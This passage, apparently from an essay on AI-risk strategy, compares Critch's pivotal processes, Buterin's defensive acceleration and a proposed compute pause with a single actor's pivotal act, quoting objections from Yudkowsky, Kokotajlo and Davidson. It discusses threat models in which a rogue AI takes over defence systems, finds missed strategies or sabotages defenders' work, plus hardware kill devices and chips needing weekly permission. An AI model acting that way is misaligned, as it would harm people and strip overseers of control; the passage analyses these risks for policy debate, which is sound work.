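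*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gives Critch's alternative, in which several states and companies would each build part of an "AI immune system". The system would include a much more secure internet and devices that can disable hardware running a rogue AI. Because it would be built piece by piece, no single step would alarm everybody. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague, since somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers, control the devices and deal with countries that refused to take part. That is a fair criticism of the devices, which carry the usual dangers of central control. It applies much less to the rest of the plan, because making software more secure doesn't require coercing anyone.

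### Defensive acceleration

Buterin advocates **defensive acceleration**, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without concentrating power in a few hands. He wants to avoid concentrating power because a central protector can itself become the danger, and because a hostile AI could take over any central system of defence. He would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo objects that societies control murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour isn't practical.

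Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received was that if superhuman AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and somebody must also slow down the dangerous ones. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it now. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. New industrial AI chips would run only while three international bodies renewed their permission every week.

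Such a pause could give a slow defence enough time to succeed. In the earlier example with a 100-day half-life, adding a year to the 180-day buffer would give defenders 99 days to spare instead of leaving them 266 days late. But the cut would also reduce defenders' computing power, so they would need to have their designs ready beforehand.

The chips also take time to deploy. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new chips carry the control, these chips will make up 90% of the total after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Governments would therefore have to agree on the pause mechanism years before they knew whether they needed it.

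### The same deadline for both plans

A pivotal process works only if the buffer is longer than the time needed to produce and install enough defences. Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, but he doubts there would be time, because in a very fast takeoff an AI six months ahead would probably find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin describes the worst case for a pivotal process, in which whoever makes one sudden discovery can then make all the later discoveries before anyone else.

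Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, replied that being six months behind seems acceptable if an AI needs years of physical construction before it can take over, because the attacker then faces installation delays too. This is a good point about attacks that need factories and robots, but it gives little reassurance about attacks on software. Yudkowsky also objected, asking why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built one to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared. Many organisations have installed security patches only after an attack, which supports his objection.

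A single actor has its own deadline, the day a rival catches up. Suppose the leader needs an average of a year to make sure its AI is safe and carry out the act, and the nearest rival needs an average of six months to catch up. The formula for early access gives the leader a one in three chance of finishing first. If faster progress cuts the rival's time to three months but the leader still needs a year, the chance falls to one in five. AI might shorten the leader's time too, but an act that has to reach hardware in every country involves much of the same slow physical work that delays a process.

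The leader must also expect resistance, because governments would defend their data centres and might attack first if they learned of the plan. An error could be worse than doing nothing, since the leader would be letting a barely tested AI act against the rest of the world. A process can still help if it is only partly finished. If it has secured only 60% of hospitals when the buffer ends, those hospitals are still safer than they were. But an actor that disabled only 60% of its rivals' computers would leave them able to continue and give them a reason to retaliate.
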